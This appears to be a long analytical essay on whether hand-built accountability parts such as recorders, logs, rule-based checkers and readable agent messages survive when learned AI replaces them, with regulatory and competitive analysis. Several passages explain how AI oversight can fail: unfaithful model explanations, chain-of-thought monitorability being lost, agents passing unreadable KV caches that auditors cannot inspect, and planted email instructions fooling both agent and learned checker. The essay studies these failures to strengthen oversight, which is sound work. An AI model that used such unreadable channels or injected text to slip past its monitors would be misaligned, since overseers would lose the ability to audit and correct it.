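The UN rules require a recorder. It must store safety-related data, protect it from unauthorised access or manipulation, and provide it in standard formats, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. A proposed amendment, listed in May in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would specify images from the seven seconds before and after an event. A car maker that replaced all its driving code with a neural network would still need the recorder, for the same reason that a trading firm has to keep its audit trail.

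### From TCAS II to ACAS X

Aviation offers a case in which people replaced hand-written safety logic with something that a computer worked out, and the authorities accepted it.

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude, then estimates how long until the two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds. If the time falls below a threshold, which varies with altitude, and the aircraft are too close in altitude, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend. It also coordinates with the other aircraft so that they don't both climb. Engineers wrote the thresholds and the rules for choosing a manoeuvre, and revised them as problem cases emerged.

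For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote down a model of how aircraft are likely to move and a cost for each bad outcome. A collision costs a great deal, and an alert costs a little because it disturbs the pilots and air traffic control. A computer then found the cheapest action in every situation by working backwards from the moment of closest approach:

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big]$$

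Here $s$ is the situation (mainly the relative altitude and the climb or descent rates), $t$ is the time left, $a$ is a possible action, $c$ is its immediate cost, $p$ is the probability of each next situation and $V$ is the lowest expected cost from there on.

For example, suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an alert. If it tells the pilot to climb now, the chance of a collision is 0.02%, so the expected penalty is 10 + 2 = 12. If it waits, there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft will turn out to be no threat and a 40% chance that the system will have to alert later, when the chance of a collision is 0.1%. A later alert has an expected penalty of 10 + 10 = 20, so the expected penalty for waiting is 40% of 20, or 8, and the system waits. A few seconds later, with less time to recover, the same calculation would favour the alert.

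The computer stores the answers in a very large table, and the equipment on the aircraft looks up the current situation in it. Nobody wrote the individual entries by hand. The developers tested the table in flight and on huge numbers of simulated encounters, and reported lower collision risk and fewer unnecessary alerts than with TCAS II. The size of the improvement depends on which encounters they simulate and how quickly pilots respond. RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aircraft equipment, published the standard for the airliner version in 2018.

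This counts against the idea that safety authorities insist on hand-written rules. By the replacement test, the TCAS II logic was there for performance, because engineers replaced it once they had something better. The authorities still required evidence, and the new table was fairly easy to test because it doesn't change in flight and the situation has only a handful of variables.

A city street has too many variables for that kind of table, which is partly why a car's checker covers only simple limits such as stopping distance. The network that proposes the manoeuvre is also much harder to test exhaustively, so cars may need a separate checker more than aircraft need hand-written logic.

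ACAS X kept the hand-built interface of TCAS II almost unchanged. It gives pilots the same kinds of instruction and coordinates with other aircraft in a compatible form. Airliners with the new system will meet others that still have the old one, so no airline could improve this interface by itself, even with a better optimiser.

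## Can learned systems provide the accountability themselves?

Aviation authorities accepted the computed table in ACAS X because its developers could show how well it worked, even though nobody had written its entries. Auditors and regulators might one day accept learned substitutes for other hand-built parts too. Regulation B and the SEC's record-keeping rule already give firms some choice of method.

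Hand-built parts that are kept to provide a record, a reason or a check are needed for that purpose only as long as no learned system can do it equally well. The main candidates are software that explains a model's decisions, language models that work in text people can read, and cryptographic proofs about models, where nobody has to read the proof.

### Explanations of a model's decisions

Ruth's lender used Shapley values to divide her 30-point shortfall between two factors, averaging each factor's effect over both orders in which they could be added. This calculation requires the model's prediction when only some of an applicant's details are given, but the Shapley formula doesn't specify how to fill in the rest.

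In this invented example, a lender's model predicts a 12% risk of default for applicants with low incomes and 4% for everyone else, and does not use location. Half the applicants live in the north of the city, where three-quarters have low incomes, and half live in the south, where a quarter do. The average prediction is 8%. Omar, who lives in the north, has a low income, so his prediction is 12%. The lender wants to know why it is 4 percentage points above the average.

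| What the software knows about Omar | Prediction if it fills gaps from all applicants | Prediction if it fills gaps from applicants who match what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| Only his income | 12% | 12% |
| Only his district | 8% | 10% |
| Both | 12% | 12% |
| **Points due to income** | **4** | **3** |
| **Points due to district** | **0** | **1** |

The 10% is the weighted average for the north's mix of incomes (75% × 12% + 25% × 4%). With that method, income adds 4 points if the software reveals it before the district and 2 points if after, an average of 3. The district adds 2 points if revealed first and nothing if revealed second, an average of 1.

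Both answers satisfy the Shapley formula. For a US refusal notice, filling the gaps from all applicants is clearly better, because matching would count Omar's district as a reason for a decision that ignored it. But filling from all applicants can also mean running the model on people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and its outputs for them mean little. An investigator looking for indirect discrimination might reasonably prefer matching, since the point assigned to the district shows that income partly stands in for where people live.

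*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into the problem in their daily work, and the study found no principled approach among them for resolving it. A lender could therefore choose, perhaps without noticing, the method that gives the least embarrassing reasons.

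*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could make a notice harder to dispute without making it more accurate, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. An insurer doesn't face this problem if its filed table sets every price.

A language model can also give reasons for its own answers. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the answer. Researchers can test this by adding something that shouldn't matter, such as a note suggesting an answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the suggested answer and its explanation never mentions the note, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the real cause. Models have often failed tests of this kind. A lender that gave an applicant such an explanation would breach Regulation B, even if the reasons looked sensible.

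*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) focuses on whether an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, which it treats as a more concrete goal than faithfulness. It cites earlier work which found that on sufficiently hard tasks the written steps become a necessary part of the calculation. By the same logic, written reasons are least trustworthy on tasks the model could do without them. Scoring a loan application from a few dozen numbers may well be such a task, so a model's stated reasons could be weakest where the law requires them.

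### Reasoning and messages that people can read

Written reasoning is more promising for supervising agents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that people can watch for signs that a model intends to misbehave because current models reason in ordinary language. The paper calls this opportunity fragile because developers could lose it by changing the rewards they use in training, or by adopting designs in which models reason through internal numbers instead of words.

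OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking such changes by having a capable language model rate the reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps that lead to the answer). It also suggests studying whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people can't. Such monitors might catch more misbehaviour, but an auditor would have to trust their conclusions without being able to check them against the reasoning.

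Messages between agents raise the same problem. As a model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token at each layer and stores them in a KV cache for later use. One model can send its cache to another, which saves the first from writing a message and the second from reading it.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to pass information from one model's cache to a different model's cache. Both models read the question. The network converts the sender's cache into a form that suits the receiver and adds it to the receiver's cache, and a learned gate controls which layers receive it. The receiver then answers.

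With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, accuracy averaged 42.6% across four benchmarks when the sender wrote its analysis in words and 48.0% when it passed its cache. With two other senders, passing the cache beat text by about 4 and 3 points. In a timing breakdown on one benchmark, writing an 80-token message took 1.3 seconds, while converting the cache took 0.09 seconds. Fu and colleagues report an average speedup of 2.5 times, which matches the average for two of the three senders (3.5 and 1.5 times). Passing the cache was 14 times faster with the third sender, which had no instruction training and wrote far too much text.

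These models are tiny by current standards, and 48% is a poor score on mostly four-option questions. The gains were also smaller for larger receivers. Still, if an improvement of this size held for the models companies use, requiring agents to exchange readable messages would make them substantially slower and less accurate.

A later audit casts doubt on what the cache conveys. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the sender facts that the receiver needed and couldn't guess, then asked the receiver a four-option question about them. To test whether the cache's content mattered, they also passed the receiver a cache from a different question. They tested three released systems, and the figures for Cache-to-Cache come from its released version with larger models.

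| System | Correct with the right cache | Correct with another question's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, which passes the whole cache between copies of one model | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm, which passes about a third of the layers | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache, which converts the cache between different models | 23% | 23% |

When the facts were in the text instead, the receivers were almost always right. In this test, therefore, Cache-to-Cache transferred nothing detectable about the particular question. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that its benchmark gains are spurious, and a cache may help a receiver in a general way that has little to do with the message.

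On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could answer alone, the same swap had little effect even for LatentMAS. Cheng and colleagues bounded the effect to within 2.8 points in either direction in all seven comparisons with Qwen3 models. They chose that margin because LatentMAS's developers had claimed an average gain of 2.8% over text.

So far, passing caches works best between copies of the same model when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. This is roughly the situation of a company running many copies of one agent. To pass caches, agents from different companies would need a trained converter for each pair of models, and they would lose the independence that MCP and A2A provide. The research is moving quickly, though. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 main methods of this kind, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*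 (2026) describes one that sends only a single layer.

When Cheng and colleagues passed LatentMAS the wrong cache, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the wrong facts. An auditor reading a text log could see that the message concerned a different question, but a log of caches would contain only numbers, and the auditor would have to run the model again to learn much from them.

Models' readable reasoning and messages weaken the claim that accountability needs hand-built parts. Models learned to reason in English from text, without hand-written rules, and this gives supervisors a better view of an agent's aims than most hand-written logs do. But models keep doing it only as long as it also performs well, and no developer can promise that the next model will. An organisation that wants to keep it has to require it, for example with a rule that agents may exchange only text. People would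 have to write that rule, and it would make a difference only if a faster, unreadable method were available.

### Proving a decision without showing the model

A lender could also prove something about its model without letting anyone read it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) bases its proposal on this idea. MPI-INF's talk summary *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that can show that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy.

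The protocol starts with a commitment. Before taking applications, the lender hashes its model $f$ together with a long random number $r$ and publishes the result:

$$C = H(f \,\|\, r)$$

Nobody can work out the model from the published $C$, and the lender can't later find a different model that gives the same $C$. When Ruth applies, the lender sends her the score $y$ and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the lender knows a model $f$ and a value $r$ that produce $C$, and that $f(x) = y$, where $x$ is Ruth's data. If the lender used one model for Ruth and another for her neighbour, it couldn't give both of them valid proofs for the same $C$.

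The proof takes $x$ as given, so Ruth still has to see her data to find out whether the lender entered the wrong card balance. The proof also doesn't show that the policy is fair, since a rule that refused everyone in one postcode would pass.

*Accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog summary of the research, suggests that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that stay true whatever the input. For example, changing an applicant's sex might never change the score. A reader can confirm this in a points table by checking that no row concerns sex. For a neural network, proving it for every possible applicant would be extremely hard. The lender could instead score each applicant twice, once with the sex changed, and prove both results with about twice the work.

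That cost has fallen quickly, although the systems below ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things:

| System | Model and input | Proving work | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, one run | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
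| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |

The zkLLM figures are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) attributes FlashProve to Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context.

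Solberg (2026) put the overhead of his own system, Sable, at 41 to 50 times for Qwen2.5-32B, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and roughly 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

An overhead of 50 times would be unworkable for most chat services, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. But a cost of 6.4 cents per loan application might not matter to a lender, and a typical credit model needs far less computation than a language model with 32 billion parameters. Proofs could therefore become practical first for rare, valuable decisions, which also tend to carry legal duties.

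The proofs also reduce the model's accuracy. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and the batch of requests, but a proof needs a calculation with exactly one answer. Solberg therefore converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, after which its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the conversion may harm useful work much less than one would expect from the 86.3% figure.

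If a company runs the ordinary version of a model but proves the whole-number version, its proof concerns a model that customers never used. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by checking a random sample of the calculation that actually ran. If a share $\sigma$ of the calculation is wrong and the checker examines $k$ random pieces, the chance of catching a cheat is $1 - (1-\sigma)^k$. With 5% wrong and 100 pieces, that is 99.4%.

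A dishonest company could also retry in secret until an attempt passed, so Song's mode for public checking uses 315 samples at its default thresholds. Those thresholds still allow a company to skip just under half the work. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and roughly 6.6 times as much computation to prove. The approach is promising but not established, because Song is one independent researcher and the main full proof was for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

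With all of these schemes, a learned model doesn't have to be readable, but they rely on a checker that people wrote. FlashProve has two, a fast one and a slow reference version in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formal proofs and its running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to read the formal statements and compare them with the paper and the code. That is much less work than reading 400 billion parameters, and it has to be done once per system instead of once per model. Proofs would let a lender replace its points table with a learned model, but the lender would then need a hand-built checker.

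### Does a check have to be independent?

The main objection to learned substitutes is that a check is worth little if it comes from the thing it checks. A model's explanation of its own decision has this weakness. Song raises the same objection to signed receipts, in which a company vouches for the model it ran, because the company signing the receipt might be cheating. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem, since a dishonest company has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement.

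Defenders of learned checkers can argue that a checker could be independent if another developer trained it on different data and showed it only the agent's actions. Hand-written checks are not necessarily independent either. A braking formula that relies on the driving network's cameras will miss whatever those cameras miss, and a company can rewrite a hash-chained log if it controls every copy. Human checks can be even worse. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

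Whether separate training is enough depends on two kinds of independence, one of which is independence of interests. This kind depends far more on who owns the checker than on whether it is learned or hand-written, because a bank controls its own checker but not one run by an auditor.

Training a checker separately from the agent may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems to, because developers train most language models on much of the same public text. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions in a year, of which 60 are random slips and 40 come from a misreading that the checker tends to share. If the checker catches 95% of the slips but only 20% of the shared misreadings, it lets through 3 + 32 = 35 harmful actions. A developer who had tested it only on random slips would have expected 5. Developers can address this by testing the checker on mistakes the agent really made, which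 take time to collect but aren't difficult to collect in principle.

Deliberate attacks are a stronger reason to prefer a hand-written check for some jobs. An attacker who plants instructions in an email may find wording that misleads both the agent and a learned checker, particularly if the two were trained similarly. Software that compares a price with Maya's £120 limit doesn't read the email, so the wording can't affect it. This advantage applies only to actions that a rule can describe. No formula can decide whether a reply to a customer gives away too much, so a learned checker may be the only practical option for that.

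If a court asks why a learned checker approved a payment, the company has to explain the checker as well as the agent. A third model that explained the checker would itself need explaining. If the company only has to meet a standard for results, it can settle the matter by testing the checker on many cases. But if it has a duty to give reasons for a particular decision, it needs either a rule that applied or a person who took responsibility, because test results don't explain individual decisions.

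Anthropic's auto mode combines these approaches. Its classifier judges the actions that no fixed rule covers, and a fixed rule returns decisions to the user after repeated blocks.

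## Do these reasons survive when competitors drop the structure?

A company can have good reasons to keep a readable rule or a hand-built check and still lose business to a rival that does without one. In the Cache-to-Cache benchmarks, for example, small models answered faster and more accurately when they passed each other caches instead of text. If that held for the models companies use, a firm whose agents had to write readable messages would be slower than a rival whose agents swapped caches, and it would lose some customers.

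### When a firm keeps the part

In simplified form, a firm keeps a hand-built part as long as

$$G < pF + L + S$$

$G$ is the yearly gain from replacing the part, $p$ is the yearly chance that an authority or court penalises the firm for replacing it, and $F$ is the penalty. $L$ is the profit lost from customers who would leave, and $S$ is the yearly cost of meeting the same need in another way, such as hiring people to review the agents' work. Raising $S$ should lower $p$, so a sensible firm would choose the cheapest combination of expected penalties and spending on $S$.

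Suppose a payments company requires its agents to exchange only readable text. The numbers in this example are invented and are in millions of pounds a year.

| Situation | Gain from replacing | Expected penalty | Customers lost | Meeting the need another way | Total cost of replacing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has switched | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Keep |
| A rival switches | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Replace |
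| A rule binds only this company | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Replace |
| A rule binds both companies | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Keep |

Before any rival switches, the company would save £4 million in running costs by letting its agents swap caches instead of messages. It thinks there is a 5% chance that this would lead to a £20 million fine, an expected cost of £1 million. It would also lose £3 million of profit from business customers who want to read the messages after a dispute, and spend £2 million on extra monitoring. The expected cost of switching is therefore £6 million, which is more than the £4 million saved, so the company keeps the messages.

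Then a rival switches and cuts its prices. If the company keeps its readable messages, it will lose £5 million of profit to the rival, so the gain from switching rises to £9 million. Customers who care about the messages also have fewer places to go, so the company expects to lose only £1 million by dropping them. It switches, even though everyone there values the messages as much as before.

In this example, enforcing the rule against the rival does more to keep the messages in use than raising the company's own risk of a fine. If the rule binds only this company, replacing the messages would cost it £8 million and gain it £9 million, even with the chance of a fine raised to 25%. If the authority enforces the rule against both companies, the rival loses its £5 million advantage and the gain falls back to £4 million. The company would then keep the messages even if the chance of a fine had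 stayed at 5%.

I chose the numbers so that the rival would change the company's decision. If the rival had taken only £1 million of profit, with the other figures as they were at the start, the company would have kept the messages without any rule, because dropping them would still have cost £6 million to gain £5 million. Firms would probably keep audit logs without a rule too, because logs slow agents down so little that a firm would gain hardly anything by dropping them.

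Interfaces between companies can survive for a different reason. $L$ is large for a firm whose customers connect through the Model Context Protocol, whatever its rivals do, but it is close to zero for a developer who works alone on one machine.

### Does competition select for firms without limits?

Some researchers expect competition to wear such limits away. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes an evolutionary argument for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist, and variants that spread at different rates. AI development has all three, because developers build different systems, copy the ones that do well, and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. On this view, hand-built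 limits can disappear without any manager deciding that they are worthless, because firms that keep them shrink or copy firms that don't.

This process is much faster when firms copy their rivals than when some firms outgrow others. Suppose firms without a certain limit have 5% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 10%. The ratio of their market share to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each year, so they need about 34 years to reach half the market. Legislators could easily act in that time. The payments company in the example switched as soon as its rival did, but managers decide whether to copy, and a rule can change their decision.

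Binding rules are therefore the main reply to the argument. Hendrycks doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable either, and he proposes remedies including limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that help competitors cooperate. But a rule removes the competitive advantage of dropping the structure only among the firms it covers. A European rule does little to protect a European firm whose customers can buy the same service from a firm in a country without the rule, unless the rule also covers services sold into Europe.

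Customers can also demand the structure, especially when they are accountable to someone else. A bank whose examiner may ask what an agent did has a good reason to refuse an agent that keeps no records, so its supplier has to provide a log to make the sale, even if no law applies to the supplier. An insurer could similarly charge more to a firm whose agents have no spending limits. Both pressures depend on customers or insurers being able to tell whether the part is there. A log or a fixed limit is much easier to check than a promise that a model behaves well.

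*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) challenges these replies. It argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI does most of that work, employers and governments will need people less, and people's votes and purchases will carry less weight. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to rejected loan applicants. In the inequality, $p$, $F$ and $L$ could all shrink over the years as the officials and customers behind them lose influence.

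This is a serious objection to relying on customers and regulators forever, but nobody can test it properly yet because no economy is close to that degree of automation. The evidence so far concerns smaller changes and is mixed.

### Looser bank guidance, a delayed AI Act and a dropped pledge

US bank supervisors loosened their expectations in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which two other agencies also issued, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should test and document their models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

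The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its circular on complex credit models in 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026). A lender that kept a points table mainly to avoid arguments with officials therefore has less reason to keep it, though it must still give accurate reasons when it refuses someone credit.

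Some details of SR 26-2 also make unreadable models easier to defend. The agencies accept that when a bank checks whether a model is sound, using measures of interpretability or comparing it with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theory. But they also recognise that risk rises with complexity, so a complex model still needs more scrutiny if the bank relies on it heavily.

The guidance may favour hand-written rules in one respect, because its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. A bank that blocks payments above a fixed limit doesn't have to consider validating that limit as a model, while a bank that uses a classifier for the same job does. The difference is small, though. Ruth's points table is still a model, because its weights come from statistics. The guidance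 also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a fixed rule gains no advantage over a language model that does the same work.

The gap for generative and agentic AI lasted less than seven months. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Under this framework, a bank can't assume that examiners will worry less about an agent because people wrote its rules.

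The OCC's AI framework covers many of the parts that banks might otherwise drop. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists limits on what a system may do, human approval for consequential decisions, and records good enough to reconstruct significant actions. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's suggested risk score also depends on whether the bank can trace an output to a reason that would support a notice to a rejected applicant. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers.

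None of this is compulsory. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks may still take it seriously, because examiners ask the questions in person. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the three agencies were already asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can audit the agents' decisions. It relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. The formal expectation for ordinary models is weaker than it was in 2025, but examiners seem to be paying more attention to agents.

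EU Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, including logging, by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in products covered by Annex I (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun. According to Recital 2, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than they had expected.

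A delay removes the expected penalty for a while, but a firm that drops a part has to put it back later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm could save €50,000 a month by running without the required logs, or €800,000 over the 16-month delay. If adding logs to a finished system cost €1 million more than including them from the start, the firm would lose €200,000 by waiting. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work required. The calculation changes if firms expect another postponement, because then they may never have to pay for the logs.

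The same regulation strengthened enforcement for some systems. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents it needs. The office can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse, of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a coding agent from a model developer, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. They don't generally cover a bank's credit model, which national authorities supervise.

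Anthropic is the clearest example of a firm giving up a limit because of competitors. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The payments company reasoned in almost exactly the same way after its rival switched.

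This example is a pledge rather than a component, and pausing is a much greater burden for a developer than keeping a log or a credential vault. The example therefore shows that a company can abandon a burdensome commitment that no outsider enforces, but not that Anthropic would drop hand-built parts that are easier to keep. Anthropic kept the log, the interface and the vault in the Managed Agents service it launched two months later.

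### Audits, standards and insurance

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in subjecting developers of the most advanced models to checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York already required such developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also requires large developers to have an annual independent audit, which the other two states don't.

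The audits begin on 1 January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts. They must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report. Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Either deadline would be hard to meet without a usable log.

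The penalties are small relative to developers' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer that just reaches the revenue threshold, and it is negligible for the leading developers. The public report may matter more, since a developer could lose customers over a bad one.

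Akerman, another law firm, describes the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols. It compares the law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose risks but doesn't assess whether an investment is good. A developer under competitive pressure could therefore weaken its protocol, much as Anthropic rewrote its own policy, and then pass the audit. The law makes it harder to abandon a safeguard quietly, but it doesn't require any particular safeguard.

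Still, the law applies to large rivals alike, which should reduce the gain from dropping safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill, and argues that the three state laws together have in effect created a national standard. A developer that wants to keep its safeguards has reason to support a rule that makes its rivals keep theirs. But large developers can afford audits more easily than a smaller firm approaching the threshold, so OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence about its motives.

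By comparison, the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September has no enforcement. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge that asks companies to use internal monitoring teams, external audits and a board committee. If all six kept to it, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, but each could gain by quietly doing less.

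Two California laws from September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says they don't require any developer to get an audit. Under one of them, however, an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm. A company that drops its audited controls loses that protection, so its expected penalty in the inequality rises even though it has broken no rule.

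This approach could also give technical standards more force. NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, covering how agents connect to other systems and prove their identity. NIST's standards are voluntary, but from 2029 anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law will have to register with the state and describe a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including NIST's. If NIST publishes a standard for permission systems and auditors use it, a company without such a system may have to explain why. This is plausible, but none of the steps is certain.

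There is much less evidence that insurers are doing anything similar. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been small, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. The report also found that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage.

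Gaps in insurance coverage could make firms more careful with their agents or less careful. A large firm that has to pay for its own agents' mistakes has more reason to limit what they can do. A small firm with £5 million in assets can lose only £5 million even if its agent causes £50 million of damage, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention. An insurer that covered the full amount would have a reason to demand logs and spending limits before selling the policy. Insurers have long set such conditions for fire and burglary, but the lawsuit figures don't show that they have started to do so for AI agents.

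### Pre-trade checks and paper ballots

The evidence from 2026 is too recent to show whether a structure lasts under competitive pressure. Two older cases cover a longer period, though neither involves AI.

Stock trading is a demanding test because some firms compete over tiny fractions of a second. In the late 2000s, some US brokers let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. Checks took time, so a broker that added them risked losing its fastest customers to brokers that hadn't.

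In November 2010, the SEC adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker generally has to control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer who would prefer looser ones. Many of the checks simply compare a number with a limit.

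The rule slowed orders slightly, but it applied to every broker with direct access to the exchanges, so customers couldn't avoid the checks by switching brokers. Brokers kept competing on speed, partly by making the checks faster. This case is very close to the last row of the table and is probably the best evidence that a hand-built check can survive intense competition when an authority controls who may enter the market.

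The rule didn't guarantee good checks. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the rule. The loss was about 38 times the fine, so the risk of it gave Knight a far stronger financial reason to build better checks than the penalty did, and it still hadn't built them. Firms can underestimate rare failures, and a rule is useful partly because it doesn't depend on each firm's estimate.

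Many US counties gave up paper ballots and later returned to them. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress gave states money to replace old voting equipment, and many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only electronically. These machines saved printing and counted votes quickly. In November 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote in a race for Congress that was decided by 369 votes. The machines had kept no paper record to recount, so officials couldn't check whether those voters had skipped the race on purpose.

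Florida's legislature voted in 2007 to return to paper ballots for most voters. Virginia withdrew approval of its remaining paperless machines in 2017, and nearly all American voters now use a system that leaves a paper record. The paperless machines might have counted every vote correctly, but nobody could show that to a losing candidate who doubted it. Paper gives officials a record that a software fault can't alter. A company might send the latest hash of its log to an outside auditor for the same reason.

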